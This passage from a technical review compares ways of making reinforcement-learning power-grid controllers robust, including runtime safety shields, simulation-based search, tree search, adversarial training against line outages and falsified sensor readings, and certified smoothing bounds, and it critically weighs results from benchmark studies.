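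The developer also needs to decide in advance how much undisturbed performance to give up. Losing 29 percentage points to survive seven more hours under attack would be a bad trade-off on almost any grid. Training can stop when newly trained attackers do no more damage than those already used in training, or when undisturbed survival falls to the agreed limit.

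## Checking actions against a model of the grid

Even a controller trained against attacks will sometimes choose a bad action, especially after an outage it has never encountered. A runtime check, or shield, simulates each proposed action before it reaches the grid and blocks or replaces any that would break a limit. The simulation starts from the grid's current state, including any lines that are out, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the controller's training.

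### Propose, simulate, decide

At each step, the policy proposes an action $\tilde a_t$. A power-flow program then predicts the loading $\hat\rho_\ell$ of every line after that action, using forecasts of demand and generation. Finally, a rule decides what to do:

$$a_t = \begin{cases}\tilde a_t & \text{if } \max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell(\tilde a_t) \le \rho_{\text{limit}},\\ \text{a replacement or fallback} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

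The policy can also propose a list of actions, with simulation used to choose among them. Marot and colleagues report that in the 2020 robustness track, all of the top ten teams simulated actions before taking them, and that the teams with learned policies "did not totally trust RL only decisions".

Baidu's winning policy proposed a set of actions, and the simulator selected among them. Dogoulis and Cordy point out that this selection step is non-differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can't adjust the policy through it. Baidu's team used evolutionary training, which tries random changes to the network's weights and keeps the ones that improve performance. This raised their score by about ten points shortly before the deadline.

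### A shield after a forced outage

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield on the 14-substation grid. Each of the 20 episodes included a forced line outage and lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In the two-level controller, a high-level policy proposes topology goals and a lower layer checks them.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
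|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| PPO policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain policy's survival. Without a forced outage, it also raised survival from 164 to 188 steps. But an average peak loading of 1.14 contradicts Malik's stronger claim that the shield satisfies hard limits "independently of policy quality or training distribution".

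The paper's appendix helps explain the overloads. The controller can only do nothing or open a line. If the simulation predicts a loading above 0.98, the shield vetoes the action and does nothing instead, without checking that doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is usually safe on an intact grid but may not be after an outage. In the three-line corridor at 270 MW, losing one line leaves the other two at 1.125 times their limits. Opening another would increase the overload, so the shield does nothing until the overloaded lines trip. Redispatching 30 MW would remove the overload, but this controller can't redispatch.

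Elsewhere, Malik describes a better rule that replaces a vetoed action with the most similar safe one. That rule still needs a safe action, and there is none in the corridor, where the only available actions are line openings.

A fixed threshold can also block useful actions. If doing nothing leaves a line at 1.14 and the policy proposes an action that would lower it to 1.00, a shield with a threshold of 0.98 blocks it. A better rule accepts any action that either respects the limit or lowers the peak compared with doing nothing. The check that de Jong and colleagues added to their imitation policies worked roughly this way.

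The shield therefore guarantees much less than Malik claims. It guarantees only that, if the simulation is accurate, any line opening that passes the check keeps loadings below 0.98 for one step.

The two-level controller survived every episode, but the shield changed its actions only about once every four episodes. The same controller was not tested under forced outages without the shield, so the shield's contribution is unknown. There was also no do-nothing baseline. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), doing nothing on an undisturbed 14-substation grid lasted 847 steps on average. A controller that rarely acts could therefore perform well across 200 steps, at least when the outage is mild.

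### Transfer to a larger grid

Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. The plain policy, the shield alone, the two-level policy alone and the combination all survived the full 200 steps, so survival can't show which design transfers best. Peak loading was nearly the same for the plain policy (0.88) and the combination (0.87). It reached 0.98 for the two-level policy alone, so adding the shield may have preserved some margin. Malik doesn't mention forced outages in this test.

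The set-up is also unclear. The paper describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but in the public benchmarks the grid with 59 lines has 36 substations. The policy is a plain neural network, which normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and Malik doesn't explain how it could run on a grid with about three times as many lines. The results would be more convincing if the policy beat the do-nothing baseline most of the time in tests that lasted at least a week and included forced outages.

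### A controller that searches for its own actions

Krame Kadurha and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a search. When the highest loading is at or below 0.90, their controller mostly returns generators towards their schedules and lifts limits on renewable output. Above that level, it simulates the effect of taking no action for ten minutes. If the predicted highest loading reaches 1.30, it starts a full search for a better action.

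The search takes candidate actions from several sources. One is a library of 907 busbar configurations, covering 40 substations, that each relieved at least one stressed grid state in earlier simulations. The controller also generates simple configurations near the overloaded line by moving one to three elements to the second busbar. To find lines worth opening, it uses line-outage distribution factors to estimate the flows after each opening, and keeps up to three lines that should leave no overload when opened.

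For generators, batteries and renewables, it solves a convex optimisation problem, a type for which standard programs reliably find the best solution. The predicted flows are

$$\hat f = f^{\text{obs}} + \Phi\,\Delta i ,$$

where $f^{\text{obs}}$ contains the observed flows, $\Delta i$ the changes in power entering the grid at each point, and $\Phi$ the sensitivity factors from the first section. The changes must add up to zero. The program looks for small, cheap changes that bring heavily loaded lines down to 95% of their limits, without asking any generator to change its output faster than it can. In the corridor, it would move 42 MW of generation to the city's side, so that each of the two remaining lines carries 114 MW instead of 135. Because the calculation starts from observed flows, the DC approximation affects only the predicted change.

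The controller then simulates each candidate for two steps with a full alternating-current calculation, taking the action once and then doing nothing. It scores each simulated state by

$$\Psi = -\sum_\ell [1-\rho_\ell]_+^2 + 200\sum_\ell (1+\kappa_\ell)\,[\rho_\ell-1]_+^2 ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise, and $\kappa_\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps that line $\ell$ has been overloaded, up to three. Lower scores are better. A line at half its limit subtracts 0.25. A line at 1.10 adds 4 on its first overloaded step and 8 on its third, when it is close to tripping. The controller takes the worse of the two simulated states, adds small penalties for redispatch and wasted renewable energy, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. It also combines actions from different regions if the simulation shows that they work better together.

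When no candidate beats doing nothing, the controller does nothing if the predicted peak stays below 1.20. Otherwise, it tries redispatch and batteries, then cutting renewable output near the overload, then cutting it across the grid, and takes the first measure that survives the simulation. Malik's shield has no such sequence of fallbacks.

This controller completed 189 of the 208 hidden test scenarios and scored 64.39. Disconnecting lines helped, but the controller still completed 679 of its 764 local runs without doing so.

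OptimCVXPY, an optimisation program published by RTE and used as one part of the controller, shows how much the check matters. On its own, it completed only 70 of the 764 runs, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. It failed in 485 runs because the generators could not make the changes it requested. The full controller, which simulates proposals before using them, completed 706 runs. Removing OptimCVXPY reduced that to 631, the largest loss from removing any part. The full controller also has other actions to use when it rejects a proposal, so the check doesn't explain the whole difference.

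### Is learning needed?

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested learned programs for suggesting and ranking actions, as well as a policy that chose actions without simulating them. The suggestions improved the score by too little to measure. The best ranking program only matched the hand-written formula, and the policy did worse after training than before.

Models were also trained to predict which actions would keep the grid running 40 to 200 steps after an outage, far beyond the two-step simulation. Given one action that led to survival and one that didn't, the simpler models ranked them correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An accurate model would be valuable because simulation is weakest at long range.

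The 2020 results are more favourable to learning. In the robustness track, the best entry without a learned policy scored 41.38 and came fifth, well behind Baidu's 59.26. Huawei's team built its controller in stages. A program that simulated about 200 selected actions scored 40 to 45, a network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning brought the score close to 50. But when Lehna and colleagues later improved the rule-based version of that controller, it did about as well as a learned one with the same actions. Some of the apparent benefit of learning may therefore have come from comparing it with rules that could still be improved.

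### Tree search

Searching for the best next action can miss a sequence that works only as a whole. Tree search simulates sequences instead. It tries an action, runs the grid forward to the next dangerous state, tries another action there, and repeats. In the AlphaZero method, which became known for mastering chess and Go, a learned policy suggests which branches to explore. At state $s$, the search follows the action that maximises

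$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} ,$$

where $Q$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $P$ is the probability the policy gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets how much this counts.

Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, used this method to win the 2022 competition, ahead of two entries without learned policies. Their agent stops searching early once it has found enough actions that lead to a calm period, and takes the one that leads to the longest survival. They replaced the neural network that normally estimates the value of a state with a formula that assumes current rewards will continue. The agent trained faster and performed better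 with the formula. The formula fails when something unforeseeable happens, but they note that a learned estimate couldn't predict such events either.

Zetto and colleagues examined how much the learned guidance matters. On the 14-substation grid without an opponent, their best tree-search controller survived an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,403 for a well-tuned PPO controller. Both figures average each training run's peak, so they somewhat overstate performance. The best tree-search controller used the simplest reward, one point for every step the grid stays up.

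In a separate comparison by Zetto and colleagues, search guided by a learned policy reached 7,250 steps, and search without one reached 7,220. The difference is probably noise, since what appears to be the same guided design reached 7,486 in another of their comparisons. The unguided version also needed less training. They suggest that simulating ahead and following physics-based rules may contribute more to good control than the learned policy does. Their evidence supports this for a small, undisturbed grid with 203 actions. With tens of thousands of actions, an unguided search would spend most of its time on useless branches.

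### Using physics to narrow the choice

Dogoulis and Cordy use learning to reduce the number of actions that a controller has to consider. They train a graph neural network to predict the highest loading $\hat R(a)$ one step after each action $a$, then turn these predictions into a Gibbs prior, a set of initial probabilities that favour low-risk actions:

$$p(a) \propto \exp\!\big(-\hat R(a)/\tau\big).$$

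If $\tau$ is 0.1, for example, an action with a predicted peak of 0.9 has 7.4 times the prior probability of one with a peak of 1.1. The controller keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predicted risk and chooses among them by combining the prior with a PPO policy's output.

On the 36-substation grid without attacks, the prior raised average survival from 1,391 to 1,774 of 2,017 steps. Each decision took 0.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 184 milliseconds for a program that simulated every action. On the 118-bus grid, where an opponent could attack one line in each of three regions, plain PPO survived 113 steps, or about nine hours, and PPO with the prior survived 435, or a day and a half. LJN, a specialised controller adapted from the winning 2023 entry, survived 718 steps but took two and a half times as long to decide. Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test episodes per grid, so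 these averages are rough. The rules may also partly explain LJN's lead, because they allow several actions at once and the controller with the prior takes only one.

A simulator recalculates the power flows for any missing line, but a neural network that replaces it may predict them badly if that line was never out in its training data. Dogoulis and Cordy did not test this. A tester could do so by withholding some outages from the training of both the prediction network and the policy.

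Physics can also guide training without any checks at run time. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) uses sensitivity factors to steer a policy towards promising line switches while it learns. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) extends the approach to generator adjustments.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for a similar purpose. Every 200 training steps, the language model reviews low-reward actions and proposes alternatives. The simulator carries out each valid proposal, and the result is added to the training data. The finished controller runs without the language model.

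Average survival on the 118-bus grid rose from 92 steps with the basic learning algorithm to 357 with the full method. On the 36-substation grid it rose from 518 to 1,028, which is puzzling because the paper gives the length of those test episodes as 864 steps. Some of the improvement came from adding a separate penalty for broken limits. A version with that penalty and an earlier form of language-model guidance survived 271 steps on the 118-bus grid. The full method increased training time from about 5 hours to 35. The 36-substation scenarios include planned outages, but Zhang and colleagues report no separate results for outages or attacks, so it isn't clear how well the method handles either.

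### Looking only a few steps ahead

A check can approve an action that causes a blackout just after the simulation ends. The 2026 challenge allows a line to be overloaded for three steps, so a one-step or two-step simulation that starts with a new overload ends before the line trips. The overload penalty in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' formula partly makes up for this. They also added a check that simulates eight steps, or 40 minutes, when a line is already overloaded and the chosen action wouldn't last that long. Removing this check reduced completed runs from 706 to 688.

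The same weakness appeared in preparing for planned outages. The configuration with the lowest predicted loading just after the outage sometimes failed later. Relying on a record of configurations that had survived the same outage in past simulations worked better.

Forecasts become less reliable further ahead, so a longer horizon is not always better. In experiments by Zetto and colleagues, assuming that current rewards would continue for 500 steps made training less stable than shorter horizons did.

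Some simulation tools also leave out effects that matter during an attack. The Grid2Op documentation describes a simulator that can chain several steps together but never disconnects overloaded lines or drains batteries. It would show a battery supplying power throughout a four-hour attack, even if the real one would run out halfway through.

### Leaving out the next attack

Krame Kadurha and colleagues include planned outages in their simulations, but not attacks. An action can therefore pass the check and still leave the grid unable to withstand the next outage. For example, in the three-line corridor at 230 MW, Malik's shield would allow opening one line, even though an attack on a second would then badly overload the third.

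To account for attacks, a controller can simulate the loss of each attackable line after each candidate action, as the N-1 expert of de Jong and colleagues did. With 22 attackable lines, this takes 23 simulations per candidate instead of one. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues needs fewer simulations. When the grid is fairly heavily loaded, it simulates the loss of only the most loaded attackable line and, if the predicted peak loading exceeds 1.7, looks for a generator adjustment to make in advance. This check is suited to opponents that prefer loaded lines, but an attacker that looks for the most damaging outage may choose a different line.

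### When the model is wrong

In these benchmarks, the controller usually checks its actions with the same power-flow equations that govern the test grid, so the main source of error is the forecast. A real operator's model would also have errors in its line data and in its estimate of the grid's current state, so the benchmark results likely overstate how well a check would work on a real grid.

Software mistakes can also make a model wrong. On the 2026 challenge platform, the sensitivity factors used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues stayed the same throughout each episode, because their code read them from a copy of the grid that the platform did not update. In the corridor, where the outage factor doubles after the first loss, an old value would understate the effect of a second outage by half. The full simulation could still reject bad proposals, but it couldn't restore good ones that the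 outdated factors had screened out.

A tester can allow for model error by lowering the threshold. If actual loading could be 25% above the prediction, which is about the worst error NESO found for the DC approximation, the check should accept only actions with a predicted loading of at most 0.80. The lower threshold will also reject many safe actions.

Neural networks can calculate power flows much faster than conventional solvers, but their errors are harder to bound. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*, its neural solver GENCO satisfied the laws of power flow about three times as closely as DC solvers in tests with up to 20 failed components. Achieving accuracy on entirely new grids without further training remains an open problem. *SafePowerGraph* (2026), a benchmark for such networks, found that changes in energy prices could increase one type of error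 by up to five orders of magnitude. A solver that handles missing lines well may therefore still fail when other conditions change.

### Running out of time

The 2020 competition gave each entry 30 minutes of computing time. If this covered all 24 weekly scenarios, it allowed an average of 37 milliseconds per step, which helps explain why every top team cut its list to at most 1,000 actions. The 2026 controller took about 84 seconds per scenario, or 42 milliseconds per step. Most steps are calm and need little computation, so the average is a poor guide to how long a decision takes in an emergency.

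Larger grids make each simulation slower. Krame Kadurha and colleagues estimate that the time for one power-flow iteration is proportional to the number of buses raised to the power of 1.5. The Korean transmission grid has 38 times as many buses as the 118-bus benchmark, so each iteration would take about 235 times as long. With the same number of candidates, the controller's slowest decision would take about 40 minutes instead of 10 seconds. This estimate is crude. Running simulations in parallel would shorten the decision time, but a large grid would probably also have more candidates to check.

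A tester should therefore enforce the time limit during the attack test. If the check has not finished when the step ends, the simulator should continue as if the controller had done nothing.

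## False measurements and defences from other control problems

A runtime check relies on the grid's measured state, so false measurements can lead it to approve a harmful action or block a safe one. In a measurement attack, the attacker falsifies the controller's observations without directly changing the grid. Many published defences for learned controllers address these attacks, and a tester needs to know which also help when the grid loses a line.

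### Changing the grid or changing the readings

In a line attack, the grid's state really changes from $s$ to $\tilde s$, and the controller observes the change correctly. In a measurement attack, the state stays at $s$ but the controller observes $s+\delta$:

$$\text{line attack:}\quad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid \tilde s, a)$$

$$\text{measurement attack:}\quad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a)$$

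False readings can therefore do harm only through the controller's own actions. A controller that never acts is immune to them, but it fails most line-attack tests.

A defence against line attacks can make false measurements more harmful, and vice versa. In the three-line corridor at 270 MW, losing a line changes the loadings from 0.75 on each line to 0, 1.125 and 1.125, and the controller has to respond strongly. An attacker could send those same numbers while all three lines are in service. A controller trained well against line attacks would then redispatch 30 MW unnecessarily, while one that had learned to distrust sudden changes might ignore a real outage. If the false readings match a real outage in every detail, no amount of training will let the controller tell them apart without another source of information.

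*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) draws the same distinction among earlier studies and also includes attackers that disturb the controller's actions. A tester should also test false readings separately from unfamiliar operating conditions. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a local distribution network. In one group of tests, an attacker falsifies only measurements, such as voltages and line loadings. In another, the readings are correct, but the household demand and solar output come from datasets the controller never trained on.

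### False readings on the 14-bus grid

Tjhay and colleagues tested one trained controller, the curriculum agent published by Lehna and colleagues, on the 14-bus grid. They ran it against three programs that falsified its readings of generation, demand and line flows. Each result is an average over 35 episodes of up to four weeks.

The random program imitates faulty equipment. At each step, it starts a new error with a set probability between 20% and 100%. Each error affects one reading, setting it to zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise multiplying it by a random factor. Errors last half an hour on average.

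The gradient-based program searches for small changes that make the policy's preferred action look less attractive. It can't read the policy's internal weights, so it raises and lowers each reading $s_i$ slightly and records the effect on $L$, the policy's score for that action:

$$g_i \approx \frac{L(s+0.01\,e_i)-L(s-0.01\,e_i)}{0.02},$$

where $e_i$ changes only reading $i$. It then moves all the readings a little in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this several times at every step of the episode. No reading may end up more than 10% from its true value. According to earlier research that the team cites, the state estimation operators use to clean up their measurements can't detect errors up to that size.

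The learned program uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how to attack. It can wait, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or change readings by up to 10% to steer the controller towards a particular action.

Total reward and survival stayed above 90% of their undisturbed levels under the random and gradient-based programs, except with the random program at its highest setting, which had a new error at every step. Under the learned program, both fell below 30%.

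| Source of false readings | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random, every step | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The learned program changed actions only 1.6 times as often as the random program at its highest setting, but did far more damage. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

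The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a changed action resembles the original. Half of it depends on the equipment that both actions move, and half on the substations that both affect. Suppose the original action moves two lines at a substation, and the changed action moves one of those lines and a generator there. Half of the moves match and the substation is the same, so the score is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Moving the same line to a different busbar counts as half a match. The formula divides by the number of moves, so it fails if either action is to do nothing, and anyone who reuses it needs a rule for that case.

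Tjhay and colleagues also calculated how often a large error in each reading coincided with a changed action. Under the gradient-based program, the most sensitive readings were the line flows and the demand at substation 9. An operator could use such a list to decide which sensors to protect or duplicate.

The learned program could choose when to attack, but it could also blank or corrupt readings outright. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, so the collapse doesn't show that errors of 10% can cause a blackout. A simple plausibility check might catch a reading of zero on a busy line. Small errors are harder to spot, as Broda-Milian (2024) found in *The ART of CityLearn* for controllers that manage energy use in buildings. There, some types of controller were far more robust than others, and training under attack reduced the damage further.

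### Measuring degradation and recovery

Tjhay and colleagues measure recovery by comparing the rewards from disturbed and undisturbed runs of the same episode. Degradation time is the number of steps from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and restoration time is the number from there to the highest reward that follows. In one example with the gradient-based program, the reward fell for about 190 steps, or 16 hours, and recovered over the next 110, or nine hours. The area between the two reward curves reflects both the depth and the duration of the loss.

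These measures can mislead on their own. The learned program was the only one that regularly caused early blackouts, yet it caused the fewest separate drops in reward (0.38 per 1,000 steps) and the shortest average degradation time. By area, it also looked milder than random errors with a 40% chance per step (109 against 146 per 1,000 steps). A run that ends in a blackout has no recovery to measure, so recovery figures make sense only alongside survival figures.

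The team also tracked how far the grid itself drifted from its undisturbed state, using the cosine similarity

$$\frac{s^{\text{adv}}\cdot s}{\lVert s^{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists of values are proportional. By this measure, restoration took an average of 1,057 steps under the learned program, nearly four days, compared with 452 under the gradient-based one.

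A tester can use the same idea for line attacks, but with a different reference, because no controller can return the grid to its undisturbed state while a line is out. It is fairer to count the steps until no line is overloaded, or to compare the run with that of a strong simulation-based controller on a grid with the same line out.

### Voltage control trained on gradient-based attacks

Adversarial training can work very well against small false readings. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang trained controllers for a distribution network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller adjusts transformers, capacitors, solar inverters and batteries to keep voltages within 5% of nominal and reduce energy losses.

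The attacker knows the controller's internal weights. It can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1, or 10% of the nominal voltage on the usual scale, so an attack can hide a serious violation. The one-step version (FGSM) calculates which way to shift the readings to push the controller towards its worst action, then shifts them that way. The multi-step version (PGD) takes up to 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each.

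Training lasted 9,000 episodes. The first 1,000 had no attacks so that the controller could learn ordinary operation. After that, attacks occurred with a probability of 50%. The table shows the results over 50 test episodes. A reward closer to zero is better, and each bus outside its voltage limits counts as one violation per hour.

| Attack in training | Reward with true readings | Violations, one-step attack | Violations, multi-step attack |
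|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| One-step | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Multi-step | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the one-step attack removed 95% of the violations under the stronger attack, which that controller had never encountered. Training on the stronger attack removed all violations under both attacks. Neither controller performed worse than before when the readings were true.

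The choice of measure mattered here too. For the controller without adversarial training, the one-step attack lowered the reward to −23.34 and the multi-step attack only to −19.96, but the multi-step attack caused far more violations. A tester who looked only at reward would have wrongly judged the one-step attack more dangerous.

But the unseen attack was similar to the one used in training, with the same target readings and the same size limit. Chung and Zhang did not try larger errors, blanked readings or a learned attacker, so their results don't show whether the defence would withstand an attack like the one that defeated the 14-bus controller.

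### Wind farms: an arms race or a zoo of attackers

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing training opponents. The simulated wind farm has two turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind steers its wake away from the rear one, which can raise the farm's total power. The baseline leaves both turbines facing the wind.

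The attacker gradually increases the errors in the sensor readings, up to 4 metres per second in wind speed and 10 degrees in wind direction. The actual wind in the tests was 6 to 7 metres per second, so the maximum speed error is more than half the true speed.

The team tried three training schemes. In the arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest attacker, which trained against the previous controller. In what the team calls synthetic self-play, each new controller trains against all earlier attackers and random noise. In ordinary self-play, one controller and one attacker learn at the same time.

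The best arms-race controller produced at least 7.9% more power than the baseline against every attacker in the final comparison. A controller trained on random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case. In one attack, false signals made it turn the turbines so far that real ones would probably have broken.

The 7.9% is not a true worst case, because the final comparison included only the strongest attacker from each scheme. During training, the arms-race attackers usually beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new attacker trained against the winner might well do more damage. The team also appears to have chosen the winner on the same five wind conditions it used for the final comparison, which favours a lucky controller. They warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

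The arms race also had the weakness shown in the earlier example with lines A and B. Some later controllers lost the ability to handle random noise or even correct readings, then regained it in subsequent rounds. Controllers trained against the zoo did best with both correct readings and random noise in nearly every round, although they too eventually lost the ability to operate with correct readings. The best controller from the arms race was not the last one, which is another reason to save every version. The experiment doesn't settle whether a zoo or an arms race is better.

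A controller without learning could not do worse than the baseline, whatever the sensor readings were. It plans the turbine angles with a wake model, and the simulation applies those angles relative to the true wind direction. False readings could remove the benefit of steering, but could not make the controller turn the turbines all the way around. Limiting the controller's actions therefore gave protection that didn't depend on the type of attack, as long as the limit used a reliable signal.

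### Robots pushed by a trained adversary

Training against physical disturbances has a longer history in robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used an adversary to push simulated machines, including a pendulum on a cart, a hopping leg and a two-legged walker. They trained the adversary and the controller in turn towards the max-min objective described earlier. They reasoned that errors in a simulator, such as the wrong friction, act on a robot like extra forces, so a controller that withstands forces should also withstand such errors.

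They trained 50 controllers per task with different random seeds. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training raised the average reward even when no adversary pushed the machines during testing. The best controllers gained less consistently. The best walker scored 5,854 with adversarial training and 5,418 without it, while the best hopper scored 3,590 with it and 3,614 without. When the team changed the machines' mass and friction after training, the controllers with adversarial training generally did better. They also did better against new adversaries, which the team trained after freezing the controllers.

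Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces make learning unstable. Two recent methods try to prevent this by changing the adversary's reward.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, reward it for the damage it does relative to the force it uses:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $c$ is the controller's cost and $w$ the force. They trained 20 controllers with each method and tested them under constant forces. On a double pendulum, the average costs were as follows (lower is better).

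| Force in the test | Lee and Lee's method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (Pinto's method) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (Pinto's method) |

During training, the adversary could apply a force of at most 5. Just beyond that limit, most of the advantage disappeared, and the pendulum fell in 78% of episodes. Strong results inside the training range are therefore weak evidence of performance outside it. On an easier task with a single pendulum, the method brought no clear gain.

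*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the adversary's reward when the robot is already close to falling, because the robot learns little from being pushed then. The method also keeps its two estimates of future reward close to each other. Against a new adversary, it had the highest average score on all four tasks, but the evidence is weak because there were only five seeds. On the walking task, it scored 300 and Pinto's method scored 258, both with standard deviations of about 50. The table also has no results for a controller without adversarial training under the same attack.

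The most convincing results come from a real robot. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) alternated in simulation between training the controller and training an attacker that disturbed both the robot's readings and its movements. The attacker received a penalty for every step on which it attacked, and learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the change from flat ground to stairs.

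On the real robot, the success rate was 85% on stairs and 90% on slopes, compared with 45% and 55% for a controller trained on random disturbances of the same kinds and sizes. With 20 attempts per terrain, these two gains are unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.02$ and $0.03$). The gains on gravel, sand and grass were smaller and could be due to chance. In simulation, constant attacks during training harmed normal performance more than occasional ones, but if the penalty was so high that the attacker rarely acted, the controller learned less.

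### Smoothness penalties

A smoothness penalty discourages a policy from changing its action sharply when its input changes slightly. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert \le K\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs.

Suppose a controller in the corridor redispatches nothing at a loading of 0.99 and 30 MW at 1.01. An attacker who raises the reading from 0.99 by 0.02 triggers the full 30 MW. A smoother rule could start at a loading of 0.90 and rise steadily to 30 MW at 1.125. The same 0.02 error changes this rule's response by less than 3 MW, and the controller still redispatches the full 30 MW after a real outage. But it also redispatches 12 MW at a true loading of 0.99, when nothing is wrong.

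During training, developers can add a penalty for the largest change in action that a small input error can cause:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \kappa \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \lVert \pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures task performance, and $\kappa$ weights the penalty. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind to imitation learning. It uses a second network to search for the worst $\delta$ and trains that network five times for each policy update.

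*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work from 2020 in which smoothness penalties improved both normal performance and robustness. However, *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) notes that smoothing a policy over all states limits the range of behaviour it can learn, and describes methods that smooth it only locally. Local smoothing suits a grid controller better because it can dampen the response to a 2% error and still allow a completely different response when a line is out.

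Topology actions limit the benefit because they are discrete. A controller can't partly split a substation the way it can redispatch 3 MW instead of 30. Even if the policy's probabilities change smoothly, the most likely action still switches to another at some point.

### Certified bounds

A penalty makes sharp changes less likely, whereas a certificate proves that they can't happen within a stated range. One common method is randomised smoothing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses it for language models, gives the standard definition. For a policy that picks one action from a list, the smoothed policy adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent choice:

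$$g(s) = \arg\max_a \Pr\big(\pi(s+\xi)=a\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the policy picks the leading action with a probability of at least $p_A > \tfrac12$, the smoothed choice stays the same for any input error with a total size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.98$, this certified radius is about 0.205.

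*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar average radius, 0.207, for its most stable policies. But the certificate covers only the smoothed policy, and the paper recommends the unsmoothed one for actual use. Smoothing lowered the success rate without attacks to about 65%.

Because an unchanged action can still be a bad one, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) aims for a guarantee on total reward over a whole episode, for every permitted sequence of false readings. This is more useful to an operator than a guarantee that the action stays the same. The guarantee still assumes that the system responds to each action according to the same rule $p$ and that the controller uses the smoothed policy.

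### What carries over to a lost line

A line loss is far larger than the errors that these certificates cover. In the corridor, the three loadings change by a total distance of

$$\sqrt{0.75^2+0.375^2+0.375^2} \approx 0.92,$$

more than four times a radius of 0.207 if the readings are on the same scale. Widening the radius until it covered the outage would be worse than useless, because it would guarantee that the controller takes the same action whether or not the line is in service.

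Pinto's idea of treating a change in the system as an extra force works better, but the force has to be very large. In the DC approximation, losing line $e$ between points $i$ and $j$ affects the other lines in the same way as adding

$$\frac{f_e}{1-(\Phi_{e,i}-\Phi_{e,j})}$$

of power at $i$ and removing it at $j$. For the corridor, this is $90/(1-\tfrac13) = 135$ MW, half of all the power it carries. The equivalent force also depends on the controller's response. After the controller redispatches 30 MW, it falls to 120 MW. A training opponent that applies a fixed disturbance can't reproduce this, so it has to disconnect the line in the simulator and keep it out for the full duration.

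Adversarial training on false readings therefore can't replace training on real outages. The voltage controllers learned to choose good actions despite misleading inputs, but the effects of those actions never changed, whereas losing a line changes them.

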